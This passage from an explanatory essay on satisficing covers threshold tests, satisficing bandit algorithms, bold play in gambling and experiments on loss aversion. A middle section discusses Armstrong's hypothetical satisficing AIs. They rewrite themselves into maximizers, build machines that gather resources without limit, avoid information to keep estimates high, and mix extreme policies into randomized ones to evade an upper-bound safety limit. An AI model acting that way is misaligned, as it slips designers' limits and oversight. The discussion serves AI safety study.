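so 738 tries guarantee the estimate. The guarantee holds for any true probability, which makes it cautious. If the true probability is near 90%, about 140 tries give roughly the same accuracy.

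Judging how likely an action is to be good enough requires some idea of how common good actions are, as well as a test result. An action that passes a test at 95% confidence is therefore not necessarily 95% likely to be good enough. Suppose the test requires 29 successes in a row, and only one action in 100 has a 98% chance of success while the rest have 89%. The poor actions rarely pass, but they are so common that only about one in seven of the actions that pass is good.

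### Averages and rare prizes

The expected-value rule needs far more data when an action's value depends on a rare outcome. C has an expected value of $1,000, but 100 tries will often suggest something else:

| Wins in 100 tries of C | Probability | Estimated expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | $0 |
| 1 | 37% | $1,000 |
| 2 | 18% | $2,000 |
| 3 or more | 8% | $3,000 or more |

C appears worthless more than a third of the time. She would need about 38,000 tries to estimate its expected value to within $100, the margin by which it passes. The same accuracy for A takes about 35 tries, because A's outcomes vary much less.

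An agent using the success-probability rule can reject C after two tries. If C had at least a 90% chance of success, it would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time, but it does so 98% of the time.

Rare losses mislead in the other direction. Suppose an action pays $1,000 but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million. Its expected value is slightly negative, but about 90% of the time, 100 tries will include no loss, and the estimated expected value will be $1,000. The estimated probability of success will be nearly right, at 100% instead of 99.9%. But this accuracy is of little help, since the success-probability rule is easy to apply here only because it ignores the size of the loss.

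### The house seller's acceptance price

So far the threshold has been fixed, but an agent may also need data to set it. In the appendix to his 1955 paper, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for his house seller, who receives offers day by day and cannot go back to one he has refused. Each day's price should equal what the seller can expect to get if he keeps the house and sets the best acceptance prices from then on. He should refuse any lower offer because he can expect to get more by waiting.

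The seller can calculate these prices by working backward from the last day. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $20,000, and he must take whatever comes on the last day. The last day's offer is worth $15,000 on average, so $15,000 is his acceptance price the day before. On the second-to-last day, he has a 50% chance of an offer above $15,000, averaging $17,500, and otherwise expects $15,000 from waiting. His expected proceeds are therefore $16,250, which is his acceptance price one day earlier.

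Once he has a price, the seller only has to compare each offer with it. But to calculate that price, he needs what Simon calls "virtually complete information" about the chances of every later offer. If he is wrong about those chances, he can lose money. For example, if offers really range from $9,000 to $15,000, a seller with three days left who uses the prices above will refuse everything until the last day and get $12,000 on average. With the right prices, he would average about $13,170.

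Simon's bounded seller, who starts high and adjusts his price as offers come in, also assumes that he could certainly sell at some price by a later date, so that he doesn't have to plan indefinitely. Simon does not say how quickly the seller should lower his acceptance price, and a seller who lowers it too slowly could make the same mistake as the one with the wrong prices.

### Satisfaction and sufficiency

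The house seller learns from every offer, including those he refuses, but often an agent can learn about an option only by choosing it. A diner has to eat at a restaurant to find out what it is like, and may have some bad meals while learning. This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that a gambler chooses between. The agent has to divide her choices between exploring options she knows little about and exploiting the one that looks best.

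Researchers usually measure an agent's performance by regret, the difference between the total reward she could expect from always choosing the best option and the total she can expect from the options she chose. Without prior knowledge of the rewards, regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices she makes. An agent who wants the best option can never stop checking the others, since any of them might have given poor results in its first few trials by chance.

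Reverdy and colleagues asked what changes if an agent wants only a good enough option, as when a foraging animal needs a minimum amount of food each day. They divided satisficing into two requirements. *Satisfaction* means that the reward reaches a threshold, and *sufficiency* means that the agent is confident enough that it does. For example, a diner might settle on a restaurant once she is 95% sure that its meals are good enough on average.

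If each reward must reach the threshold by itself, Simon's two-valued pay-off makes finding the option most likely to succeed an ordinary bandit problem. For normally distributed rewards, Reverdy and colleagues showed that the agent can use the same algorithms whether the threshold applies to the mean or to each reward. Their term "robust satisficing" concerns the chance that a reward falls short, whereas Ben-Haim's use of it concerns how much error an estimate can withstand.

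Their definition of regret counts a loss only when the agent chooses an unsatisfactory option without being sufficiently confident in it. If she accepts some chance of being wrong, she explores a finite number of times and her regret stays finite. If she accepts none, she keeps exploring, and their algorithm's regret grows logarithmically.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, point out that the first result depends on counting some errors as zero regret. Suppose she settles on an option when she is 95% sure it averages at least $900, and there is a 5% chance that it averages $800. Her expected loss is then $5 per choice, or $5,000 over 1,000 choices, but none of this counts as regret.

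### How the loss can stay finite without ignoring errors

Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, count every choice of an unsatisfactory option, however confident the agent was. Over N choices, their satisficing regret is

Σ max(t − μₖ, 0)

where t is the threshold and μₖ is the true mean of the option she takes on her kth choice. Because the formula uses means, A and C would both add nothing to her regret with a threshold of $900. To apply the success-probability rule, she can score each reward as 1 or 0 and set the threshold at 0.9.

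Their simplest algorithm, Simple-Sat, first tries every option once. After that, on each trial, it chooses the option with the highest average so far if that average reaches the threshold, and otherwise chooses at random. Michel and colleagues proved that if some option's true mean is above the threshold, the total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the agent continues.

She chooses an unsatisfactory option again in only two cases. In the first, its average is misleadingly high, which becomes exponentially less likely the more often she tries it. In the second, no option's average reaches the threshold, so the satisfactory option's average must be misleadingly low. She then chooses at random, so she is as likely to try the satisfactory option as any other, and its average soon rises to the threshold. In both cases the probabilities shrink so quickly that their sum is finite.

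Suppose one option averages $1,000 and another $800, both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $100, and the threshold is $900. The proof implies that she will choose the worse option at most five times on average, for a total loss of at most $500. If the better option averaged only $910, the limits would rise to 203 choices and $20,300. A finite loss can still be large when the best option is barely above the threshold.

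This result contradicted a claim by Reverdy and colleagues that even a satisficing agent's regret must grow logarithmically. Michel and colleagues traced the mistake to a theorem about finding *all* options above a threshold, whereas a satisficer needs only one. *Correction to “Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems”* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2021) had repaired the proof of a different theorem. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) had also shown that regret can stay finite if the agent knows the threshold.

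Simple-Sat works badly if no option reaches the threshold, because it may keep choosing at random forever. A second algorithm, Sat-UCB, also calculates an optimistic estimate for each option, its average plus a margin for uncertainty. When no average reaches the threshold, Sat-UCB chooses at random among the options whose optimistic estimates do. If no optimistic estimate reaches it either, Sat-UCB looks for the best option, using a standard method called UCB1. Its ordinary regret then grows logarithmically, as a maximizer's does.

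Michel and colleagues tested Sat-UCB on 20 options, four of which were satisfactory. Its satisficing regret levelled off, while the standard algorithms' regret kept growing because they went on testing poor options. When the threshold was set above every option's mean, Sat-UCB usually did slightly worse than UCB1 because it made more of its early choices at random.

These limits on regret become useless if some options fall only just short of the threshold, since it takes very many tries to tell them from satisfactory ones. This always happens when a seller can charge any price and average profit changes smoothly with the price. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, solved the problem with an algorithm called SELECT, which works in rounds:

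1. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while and picks one of that algorithm's choices at random as a candidate.
2. It chooses the candidate a set number of times to collect data.
3. It keeps choosing the candidate until a cautious estimate of its mean, the average minus a margin for uncertainty, falls below the threshold. Then a new round begins.

The limit on SELECT's regret depends on how far the best option exceeds the threshold, so options just below the threshold don't raise that limit. SELECT never stops checking its candidate, because an agent who tests for a fixed time and then commits permanently may get stuck with a bad option, so her expected loss grows with every choice.

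An algorithm with a low expected loss can still have a small chance of a very large loss. Feng and colleagues found that this is true of SELECT, and designed a version, SELECT-LITE, that makes very large losses much less likely while keeping the expected loss finite. An ordinary maximizing algorithm with logarithmic expected regret cannot make very large losses this unlikely.

### When the threshold is out of reach

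Tamatsukuri and Takahashi studied a rule that needs no margins for uncertainty. The agent gives each option the score

n × (average reward − threshold)

where n is the number of times she has tried it, and chooses the option with the highest score. Suppose one option has succeeded in 40% of seven tries and another in 60% of two, to use their rounded figures. With a threshold of 70%, the scores are −2.1 and −0.2, so she chooses the second, which she knows less about. With a threshold of 30%, the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, so she stays with the first, although its average is lower. The rule thus favors unfamiliar options when nothing is good enough and familiar ones when something is.

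Each time she tries an option, its score changes on average by the option's true mean minus the threshold. An unsatisfactory option's score therefore tends to fall as she keeps choosing it, until another option overtakes it. A satisfactory option's score tends to rise, so she keeps choosing it. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved that if at least one option's true mean is above the threshold, she eventually chooses only satisfactory options.

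They also argued that her ordinary regret stays finite if the threshold is halfway between the best and second-best means. They acknowledge in a footnote that this proof relies on approximations, but the regret stayed below the calculated limit in their simulations. In one simulation, the options had success rates of 50.1% and 49.9%, and after a million tries the rule almost always chose the better one. But an agent must already know a great deal about the options to place her threshold in a gap that narrow.

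If the threshold is above every mean, all the scores fall. Each time she chooses the best option, she pushes its score down until a worse one overtakes it, so she keeps switching. In the long run, the scores fall at the same rate, so she tries each option in inverse proportion to how far its mean falls short of the threshold. With a threshold of 100% and options that succeed 90% and 50% of the time, the shortfalls are 10 and 50 points, so she gives the worse option one try in six indefinitely. If the threshold were 91%, the worse option would get one try in 42.

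*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, the November 2026 analysis of this rule, confirmed the problem in 1,000 simulations with eight options. With the threshold fixed at 100%, regret grew linearly. The analysis also tested a version that lowers the threshold as evidence comes in. This version adds a margin to the best average so far, and the margin shrinks as the other options look more clearly worse. If the sum is below the original threshold, it becomes the new threshold. This version had less regret than an improved version of Sat-UCB, although the proof of finite regret does not cover a moving threshold.

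The analysis also found that the rule values each option as if the agent had mixed its average with the threshold:

estimate = (1 − s) × threshold + s × average reward

where s is the option's share of all tries so far. Suppose the threshold is 60% and an option has succeeded in 20% of its 50 tries. After 100 tries in total, its estimate is 40%. If she then ignores it until the total reaches 1,000, its estimate rises to 58%, although she has learned nothing new about it. If her preferred option gets worse, she will therefore return to an abandoned one more readily than its record justifies. This may be useful if rewards change over time, but it is a mistake if they do not.

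### Changing rewards and limited budgets

The guarantees of finite loss assume that each option's mean stays the same. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026) proved in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* that a single change at an unknown time is generally enough to invalidate them, even if some option is satisfactory throughout. An agent who has settled on a good option has to watch for a fall in its rewards. If she reacts to every bad spell, she will often return to unsatisfactory options because of bad luck alone, but if she waits for stronger evidence, she loses more before noticing a real fall. When such a change is possible, the lowest achievable loss generally grows logarithmically with the number of choices, so it roughly doubles when that number rises from 1,000 to 1 million. The loss can stay finite if one option is always satisfactory and no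 satisfactory option ever becomes unsatisfactory, because she then has no fall to watch for.

A limited budget causes a different difficulty. In *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026), a retailer who wants good service in every period might spend so much on stock early that nothing is left for later. Service is judged period by period rather than by the total, so a very good period cannot make up for a bad one. The algorithm reserves part of the budget in case random costs run high, and tests both the rewards and the resource use of each candidate plan. With these precautions, the expected loss can again stay finite if a satisfactory plan exists.

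Here a plan may choose among options at random, and it is satisfactory if its overall mean reaches the threshold. If the threshold is $900 and two options average $1,200 and $600, tossing a coin between them each day incurs no regret. Alternating between them incurs $300 of regret every second day, although the expected total is the same. The coin toss is hardly an improvement for someone who needs $900 each day, because it still picks the lower option about half the time.

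Other recent work extends the finite guarantee to larger problems. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026) extends it to agents that choose combinations of options, such as the radio beams and data rates for several users at once. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner extend it to agents whose actions affect the situation they face next, in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*. Their proof assumes that the agent can always return to any earlier situation, so it doesn't apply to someone who might lose all her money while learning which investments are safe.

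## Decisions made in stages

A plan can be too risky even if every step is good enough. If the person must complete ten independent steps to get her $900, each with a 90% chance of success, her overall chance is about 35%. For a 90% chance overall, she needs about a 99% chance at each step.

She can divide the risk unevenly among the steps. The chance that at least one step fails is never more than the sum of each step's chance of failure, whether or not the steps are independent. If one step is hard to make safe, she could allow it a 5% risk and limit the other nine to 0.5% each.

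The overall chance can also be much higher than 35%. If one official approves either all ten of her forms or none of them, her chance remains 90%. If she can instead retry each failed step once, with the same 90% chance, each step's chance of success rises to 99% and the whole plan's to just over 90%.

### Reaching a target in an unfavorable game

In some plans, the agent can choose how much to risk at each step. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied this choice in a 1965 book about a gambler who needs a fixed sum. She wins or loses the amount she stakes, and she plays until she reaches the sum or runs out of money.

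Suppose she has $500, needs $1,000 and is playing American roulette, where a bet on red wins 18 times in 38. She has about a 47% chance of succeeding if she stakes the whole $500 at once, but less than 1 chance in 10²² if she bets $1 at a time. Lehman, Leighton and Meyer show in *Gambler’s Ruin* that with $1 bets on red, the chance of getting m dollars ahead before going broke is below (9/10)ᵐ, however much money the gambler starts with. Even a billionaire making $1 bets has less than 1 chance in 37,000 of getting $100 ahead.

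Small bets do badly because the casino takes a share of everything she stakes, on average 1/19 of each bet. Since she finishes with either $1,000 or nothing, her average final sum is $1,000 times her chance of success. Therefore

chance of success = (500 − average total staked / 19) / 1,000

A single $500 bet costs her about $26 on average, which leaves her a 47.4% chance of winning. If she bets $1 at a time, she will make about 9,500 bets on average, according to a formula in Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must*, and the casino's share of those bets is almost her entire $500.

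Dubins and Savage proved that in an unfavorable game of this kind, the gambler can do no better than bold play, which means staking everything she has or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less. For example, if she has $600 and needs $900, she bets $300. If she loses, she bets her remaining $300 to get back to $600. Her chance of reaching $900 is 63%, compared with 67% if the game were fair.

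Other strategies can do as well as bold play. Random's *Optimal Strategies*, part of an online course on probability, proves that there are infinitely many. A gambler with $300 and a target of $1,000 could bet all $300, as bold play requires, or bet $200 and, if she wins, bet all $500. Either plan can give her a 27% chance of reaching the target if she plays the rest of the game optimally.

In a favorable game, the gambler should bet as little as possible each time. If she had the casino's 20 in 38 chance of winning each bet, $1 bets would almost certainly take her from $500 to $1,000, while a single $500 bet would succeed only 53% of the time.

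A limit on the size of bets can make bold play a mistake. The argument in Schweinsberg (2018), *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, applies to a gambler who has $490, wants $1,000 and can bet at most $300. If she plays boldly, betting $300, and loses, she has $190, and three wins in a row would take her only to $980. If she bets $290 and loses, she has $200, and three wins in a row would take her to exactly $1,000. If she wins the first bet, she needs only one more win in either case. The smaller bet is therefore better if wins are rare enough. Schweinsberg proved that when the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, bold play is not optimal in any unfavorable game.

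An agent who maximizes expected value would not play roulette, because every bet loses money on average. An agent who requires a 90% chance of $1,000 would also refuse. In a game that is fair or worse, her average final sum cannot exceed what she starts with, so with $500 she has at most a 50% chance of reaching $1,000. Bold play suits an agent who gains nothing by keeping the $500 and will accept the best chance available.

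### Keeping track of the distance to the target

The bold gambler needs to know how much money she has before she can choose a bet. An agent who maximizes expected value can often plan without this information, because the expected value of a total is the sum of the expected values of its parts.

Suppose the person can collect money in two stages. In the second, she can take a certain $100 or a 45% chance of $200. The gamble is worth $90 on average, so an expected-value maximizer takes the $100 whatever happened earlier. If the person wants the best chance of having $900, her choice depends on how much she already has:

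| Money after the first stage | Chance of $900 with the certain $100 | Chance of $900 with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| $700 | 0% | 45% |
| $750 | 0% | 45% |
| $800 | 100% | 45% |

The second stage also affects the person's choice in the first. Suppose the first stage offers a certain $750 or an even chance of $700 or $800. Both options have an expected value of $750, so the expected-value maximizer is indifferent. But the certain $750 gives the person a 45% chance of reaching $900, while the coin toss gives her a 72.5% chance, the average of 45% if she gets $700 and 100% if she gets $800.

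She can still plan by working backward from the last stage. For each amount of money she might have by then, she finds her best chance of success, then uses these chances to choose in the stage before. If the later options don't depend on earlier events, she needs to know only how much money she has, not how she got it. Anyone whose utility isn't proportional to money generally needs to know this amount too, because the utility of a further $100 depends on how much they already have.

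### The game show

An agent that decides in stages can apply its threshold to each act separately or to its whole policy. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* invented a game show in which the choice makes a difference. A contestant tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. Her target is an expected total of 9 paperclips.

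Suppose she takes the first offer that meets her target. If she wins the toss, she will accept the 9 paperclips. She can foresee this before the toss, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would wait for the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. The contestant can therefore meet her target by becoming a maximizer, but not by staying as she is.

Armstrong added the example to his post, where it supports a broader argument about AI systems that can rewrite themselves. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. Whatever its plan, a satisficing AI can therefore expect to do at least as well by becoming a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry it out. If the plan is complicated and the AI can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer is also the easier way to reach the target. Armstrong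 concluded that unless programmers find a very good way to forbid this rewriting, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

The first part of the argument shows only that becoming a maximizer is good enough whenever staying a satisficer is. In *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong describes maximizing as compatible with satisficing, a weaker claim than the one in the title of the earlier post. Whether the AI would rewrite itself depends on which acceptable action it finds first, and therefore on how easy the rewriting is.

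One commenter asked why an AI would change if it already expected to meet its target. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer would satisfy the AI's requirement, while staying as it was might not. Another commenter asked why the AI couldn't make the same decisions as a maximizer without rewriting itself. The game show was a reply to this question. A contestant who always takes the first satisfactory offer cannot rely on herself to turn down the 9 paperclips.

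But she could solve that problem with a much smaller change. She could make a binding promise to refuse the first offer, which would raise her expected total to 9, and remain a satisficer in every other decision. She could also keep her threshold and drop only the habit of taking the first satisfactory offer, since 10 paperclips are satisfactory too.

A different objection was that the example confuses two kinds of agent. If the contestant is content with an expected total of 9, the commenter argued, she should be content before the toss, because the game can give her that. If she is instead a maximizer who gets no benefit from paperclips beyond the ninth, she has no reason to prefer 10 to 9. The commenter is right about the maximizer, because with outcomes capped at 9 she expects 8.5 whatever she does, so rewriting herself would not help. But the commenter's first argument is mistaken, because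 the game is worth 9 only to someone who will refuse the first offer.

### Choosing a whole policy

The contestant avoids the problem if she chooses a whole policy before the toss and carries it out without reconsidering. Refusing the 9 paperclips is then part of a policy that meets her target. Some commenters described such an agent in terms of updateless decision theory, under which an agent evaluates policies from the point of view it had before it learned anything.

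Armstrong inferred that this kind of satisficer would behave as a maximizer in many situations. A commenter replied that it would still be closer to an ordinary satisficer, because it could use its original tie-breaker whenever several policies met the target. In the game show, only one policy meets the target, because 9 is the highest possible expected total. Suppose the host adds a third prize of 12 paperclips for a contestant who also turns down the 10. A maximizer would wait for the 12, for an expected total of 10. The satisficing contestant could stop at the second prize, because that policy gives her an expected total of 9.

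Another commenter pointed out that an agent might want enough of several things, and maximizing one could leave too little of another. Armstrong suggested combining two targets by taking the smaller of the two surpluses, meaning the amounts by which each quantity exceeds its target, and requiring its expected value to be above zero. This is stricter than two separate targets. Suppose an agent wants at least 9 paperclips and at least 9 staples in expectation, and a coin toss will give it either 13 paperclips and 7 staples or 7 paperclips and 13 staples. It expects 10 of each, so it meets both separate targets. But the smaller surplus is −2 whichever way the coin lands, so the agent fails the combined target.

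A satisficer could reach its target by building a machine that gathers resources without limit, and the machine might continue after the satisficer had enough. A commenter suggested that a satisficer might instead make modest requests, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. Both plans may be good enough, so the threshold alone doesn't decide between them.

Armstrong's agents with an upper limit on expected utility can't simply maximize it, and their choices can look strange when judged as whole policies. Suppose an agent wants an expected payment between $400 and $600, and the possible payments are $0, $500 and $1,000. Someone will remove one of the three at random, and the agent will choose between the other two. If it makes a fixed choice for each pair, only two policies keep the expected payment in that range. One is to choose $0 over $500, $500 over $1,000, and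 $1,000 over $0. This gives an expected payment of $500, but no ranking of the three payments would produce these choices.

The agent could also choose at random from each pair and get the same average. Armstrong saw a similar weakness in using the design as a safety measure. The agent can mix an extreme policy with a deliberately inefficient one, which brings the average below the upper limit but leaves some chance that the agent carries out the extreme policy.

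### Avoiding information

An agent that must meet its target at every stage may have a reason to avoid learning. Armstrong's AI, for example, blinds itself to keep its expected utility above 9. The estimates an agent might hold after learning something must average to its current estimate, so news that could raise the estimate could also lower it. If the AI expects 9.5 paperclips, bad news could easily lower its estimate below 9. If it expects 12, it could safely read a report that would change its estimate to either 10 or 14.

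An agent that has not yet met its requirement may instead look for information that will probably help it do so. In the comments on *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, Armstrong imagined an agent that wants its confidence in some claim to be between 40% and 60%. Watching a video would settle whether the claim is true. If the agent is 50% confident, it should avoid the video. If it is 30% confident, watching the video won't help, but it could ask an unreliable person to watch it and describe it vaguely. Armstrong guessed that this might give the agent a 20% chance of ending up in the range.

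A carefully designed report could do better. It could leave the agent 40% confident, which is within the agent's preferred range, 75% of the time, and certain that the claim is false the rest of the time. These results average to 30%, as they must.

The person with the bill could do something similar if she had to be 90% sure of success but was only 81% sure. A friend who knew the outcome could agree to warn her of some failures and otherwise stay silent. If he warned her of 10 failures in every 100 cases, she would succeed in 81 of the other 90, so she could be 90% sure whenever he said nothing. Her overall chance of success would still be 81% unless she could use a warning to prevent a failure.

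A commenter worried that an AI could decide to trust a news source that always supported its plans. Armstrong replied that the AI would have to make this decision before it became biased, so it would judge the consequences by its existing beliefs. Changing how it weighs evidence would therefore not let it escape the rule about averages.

Armstrong's *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* gives a general condition for information to be harmless. If an agent can rewrite itself before it receives the information, it never loses by receiving it, because it can become an agent that ignores the information. A whole-policy limit avoids Blau's dilemma for the same reason. An agent that can't rewrite itself beforehand may prefer not to know.

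### When to stop checking

Other agents, like the AI that keeps recounting its paperclips, never stop checking. Suppose the person has to hand over exactly $900 in cash and thinks there is a 20% chance she has miscounted it. Each recount halves the chance of an error. If she requires a 90% chance of being right, one recount is enough. If she wants the highest possible chance and recounting has no downside, she will keep recounting forever.

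Even a small cost per recount would make a maximizer stop recounting. If an error costs her $900 and each recount takes a dollar's worth of her time, the first recount saves her $90 on average and the seventh saves $1.41. The eighth would save only 70 cents, so she stops after seven. An AI is more likely to check endlessly if its designers give it one goal and no other use for its time and resources.

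A commenter on *Agents that don't become maximisers* thought that an agent with an acceptable range might also have this problem, because it could try to gain unlimited intelligence and resources just to have a 99.999% chance of staying in the range instead of 99.9%. Armstrong replied that the range applies to expected utility, so the agent has no need to do this. If success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, a 90% chance of success has an expected utility of 0.9, which is within a range of 0.8 to 1. Doubts about its sensors or calculations might reduce the chance to 89%, but an expected utility of 0.89 is still within the range.

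However, although a threshold makes endless checking unnecessary, the agent is still free to do it, because a 99.999% chance of success is also in the acceptable range. The agent also has to apply the threshold to the plan as a whole rather than to each step. If the plan has ten necessary steps and the agent stops checking each one as soon as it is 90% safe, the overall chance of success is back to 35%.

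### Keeping an expected total within a range

Dima and colleagues designed an algorithm that applies a target to the whole policy but lets the agent act one step at a time. The agent knows the probability of every result of every action. It can never return to an earlier state, so every task ends. Each step adds to a running total, such as money earned, and the user specifies an acceptable range for the expected total.

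For a single total, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent works backward from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals it can still achieve from each state and after each action.
2. In its current state, it picks a candidate action. It can use any criterion, such as safety.
3. It moves the acceptable range up or down just far enough to fit within what that action can achieve, and shrinks the range if it is too wide.
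4. If it had to move the range, it also picks an action for which the range moves in the opposite direction. It then chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that keep the average within the original range and make the first candidate as likely as possible.
5. After acting, it sees which state it has reached and sets a new range for the rest of the task. It sets these ranges so that, averaged over all the states it might have reached, the expected total stays within the range for the action it took.

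The agent repeats steps 2 to 5 until the task ends.

In the game show, the possible expected totals before the toss run from 8.5 to 9. A target of 9 is at the top of this range, so after the toss the contestant's new target is the highest total still possible, which is 8 if she loses and 10 if she wins. She therefore turns down the 9 paperclips without having to become a maximizer. If her original target were 8.75, halfway up the range, her new target after winning would be 9.5, and she would toss another coin to decide between 9 and 10.

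The algorithm can also handle several totals at once. A shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than €1 each on average. The acceptable results then form a region instead of a range. The exact set of achievable results may have a complicated shape, so the agent uses a simpler shape inside it, such as a triangle for two totals or a tetrahedron for three. Each corner is the result of a policy that the agent could follow. At each step, the agent picks one candidate action freely and one in the direction of each corner, then finds suitable probabilities for choosing among them.

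Dima and colleagues proved that the expected totals will be acceptable if the agent's model of the world is correct and the simpler shape contains an acceptable result. The calculations remain manageable as the number of totals grows, although they have not proved how long it takes to find the policies for the corners. In simulations with up to eight totals, the average number of attempts was less than 2n + 1, where n is the number of totals, so eight totals took fewer than 17 attempts on average.

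The algorithm needs a model of the world, which an agent may not have. Dima and colleagues suggest that an agent without one could learn the necessary values by trial and error, and report that preliminary experiments with a single total were promising.

### Turning probabilities into totals

An agent can be guaranteed a certain expected total and still often fall short of it. Suppose the person first receives either $0 or $200, with equal chances, and can then collect any amount up to $1,600. She asks for an expected total of $900. This is halfway between the lowest and highest expected totals, $100 and $1,700, so the algorithm sets her second-stage target at $800, whichever amount she received first. If she collects exactly $800, she ends up with either $800 or $1,000. Her expected total is $900, but she can pay her bill only half the time. If she instead subtracted what she had already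 received from $900, she could collect $900 after receiving nothing and $700 after receiving $200, and always have enough.

The algorithm can handle this if she uses Simon's two-valued pay-off as the total. The expected total is then her probability of success, so requiring it to be between 0.9 and 1 applies the success-probability rule to her whole policy. The agent's description of each state must include how much money she has, because that amount is needed to determine which final states count as successes.

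The user can limit several probabilities in the same way, for example by requiring at least a 90% chance of paying the bill and at most a 5% chance of missing the rent. These events don't have to be independent, but some policy must be able to meet all the limits. To limit the chance that either goes wrong, she would have to treat that as another event with its own limit.

The algorithm may make the agent fail on purpose. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a storm. Without a storm, the agent always succeeds. In a storm, it can either prevent failure without any downside or let it happen. The user requires an overall chance of success between 90% and 100%. The middle of this range, 95%, corresponds to a 50% chance of success in a storm. Once the storm arrives, the algorithm centres the range on 50% and keeps its width of 10 percentage points, so the acceptable chance of success is between 45%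 and 55%. The agent therefore has to let itself fail in about half of storms, even though it could always succeed.

Dima and colleagues regard this tendency to avoid maximizing as an advantage over ordinary satisficing. It makes sense for a powerful AI if its designers distrust the goal they have given it and fear what it might do to achieve that goal fully, but not for someone who just wants to pay a bill. An agent with a single total can avoid the problem by stretching the range to fit the new situation. The acceptable chance of success in a storm then runs from 0% to 100%, so the agent is free to prevent every failure. Dima and colleagues say this is not feasible with more than one total.

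## How people and animals choose when they have a threshold to reach

Unlike the person with the $900 bill, most participants in laboratory experiments have no obvious threshold to reach. Many researchers have therefore looked for a threshold that participants already have in mind, usually zero, the boundary between winning and losing. Other researchers set a threshold or ask participants to state one.

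### The overall chance of winning or losing

In 2005 the decision researcher John Payne asked people how they would improve a gamble with five equally likely outcomes: $100, $50, $0, −$25 and −$50. They could choose which outcome to add money to. Adding $10, for example, raises the expected value by $2 whichever outcome it goes to. A risk-averse person would add it to the −$50, where it adds the most utility. Adding it to the $0 instead raises the overall chance of a gain from 40% to 60%.

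Payne's 375 respondents were most sensitive to changes that raised the overall chance of a gain or lowered the overall chance of a loss. In a second study, with 151 respondents, reducing the chance of a loss mattered even when doing so lowered the expected value. Payne concluded that theories of choice among such gambles need to include the overall chances of winning and losing.

The psychologist Lola Lopes had already built a theory that includes a chance of success. In her account, people judge a gamble in two ways. They average its outcomes, giving extra weight to the worst ones if they want security and to the best ones if they want potential. They also ask how likely the gamble is to reach their aspiration level. To calculate the average, start with the lowest outcome and add each step up to the next outcome, multiplied by a weight h(D), where D is the chance of getting at least that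 much:

h(D) = wDˢ⁺¹ + (1 − w)[1 − (1 − D)ᵖ⁺¹]

Here w is the importance of security relative to potential, and s and p set how strongly the person attends to the worst and best outcomes. If s and p are both zero, the result is the ordinary expected value. If both are 1, someone who cares only about security (w = 1) and someone who cares only about potential (w = 0) value the four options as follows:

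| Option | Security only | Potential only | Chance of at least $900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $810 | $990 | 90% |
| B | $900 | $900 | 100% |
| C | $10 | $1,990 | 1% |
| D | $881 | $899 | 90% |

The two judgments can conflict. Someone who cares only about potential would value C most, but C is the least likely to pay her bill. The theory can describe many kinds of people, but it is hard to refute because, with suitable values of w, s, p and the aspiration level, it can fit many patterns of choice after the fact.

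### Looking for a jump at zero

Payne's gambles were also complicated. A person comparing two gambles with five outcomes each has 20 numbers to consider, and counting the losses is an easy shortcut. Zeisberger (2022), in *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, used simpler lotteries with four equally likely outcomes. In the main task, 141 students chose between these two:

- −€45, +€0.50, +€1 and +€52
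- −€40, −€1, −€0.50 and +€56

The second lottery has a higher expected value (€3.63 against €2.13) and a slightly lower variance, but it loses money 75% of the time, compared with 25% for the first. Although most of those losses are tiny, 68.8% of the students chose the first lottery.

A strongly curved utility function could also produce this choice, because it makes small amounts near zero matter more than differences between large ones. To check, Zeisberger shifted the middle outcomes so that both lotteries were equally likely to lose money. Only 41.8% chose the counterpart of the first lottery when both had a 75% chance of loss, and 51.1% did when both had a 25% chance. Curvature alone would not explain these drops, so Zeisberger suggests that utility jumps at zero.

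People also preferred the lottery with fewer losses when they chose repeatedly. A group of 47 people who knew the odds made 50 choices, and picked that lottery in 74% of the first ten and 73% of the last ten. Another 54 people had to learn the outcomes from experience. They showed almost no preference at first, picking it 53% of the time, and picked it in 62% of the last ten choices, although that final figure could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.057).

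In *No aspiration to win?*, Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015) had looked for the same jump in two experiments. If utility jumps at zero, moving an outcome from just below zero to just above it should make a lottery much more attractive. Participants' valuations showed no such effect, with either simple or complex lotteries.

The difference in tasks might explain the disagreement, although the effect does not require a side-by-side comparison. Diecidue and colleagues measured the certain amount that each lottery was worth to a participant, while Zeisberger's students compared two lotteries and could simply count the minus signs. But in another of Zeisberger's experiments, each of 74 participants saw only one lottery and chose how much of their money to invest in it. In the last ten rounds, participants invested an average of 68% in the lottery that rarely lost and 39% in the one that usually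 lost.

### Whether zero is the right threshold

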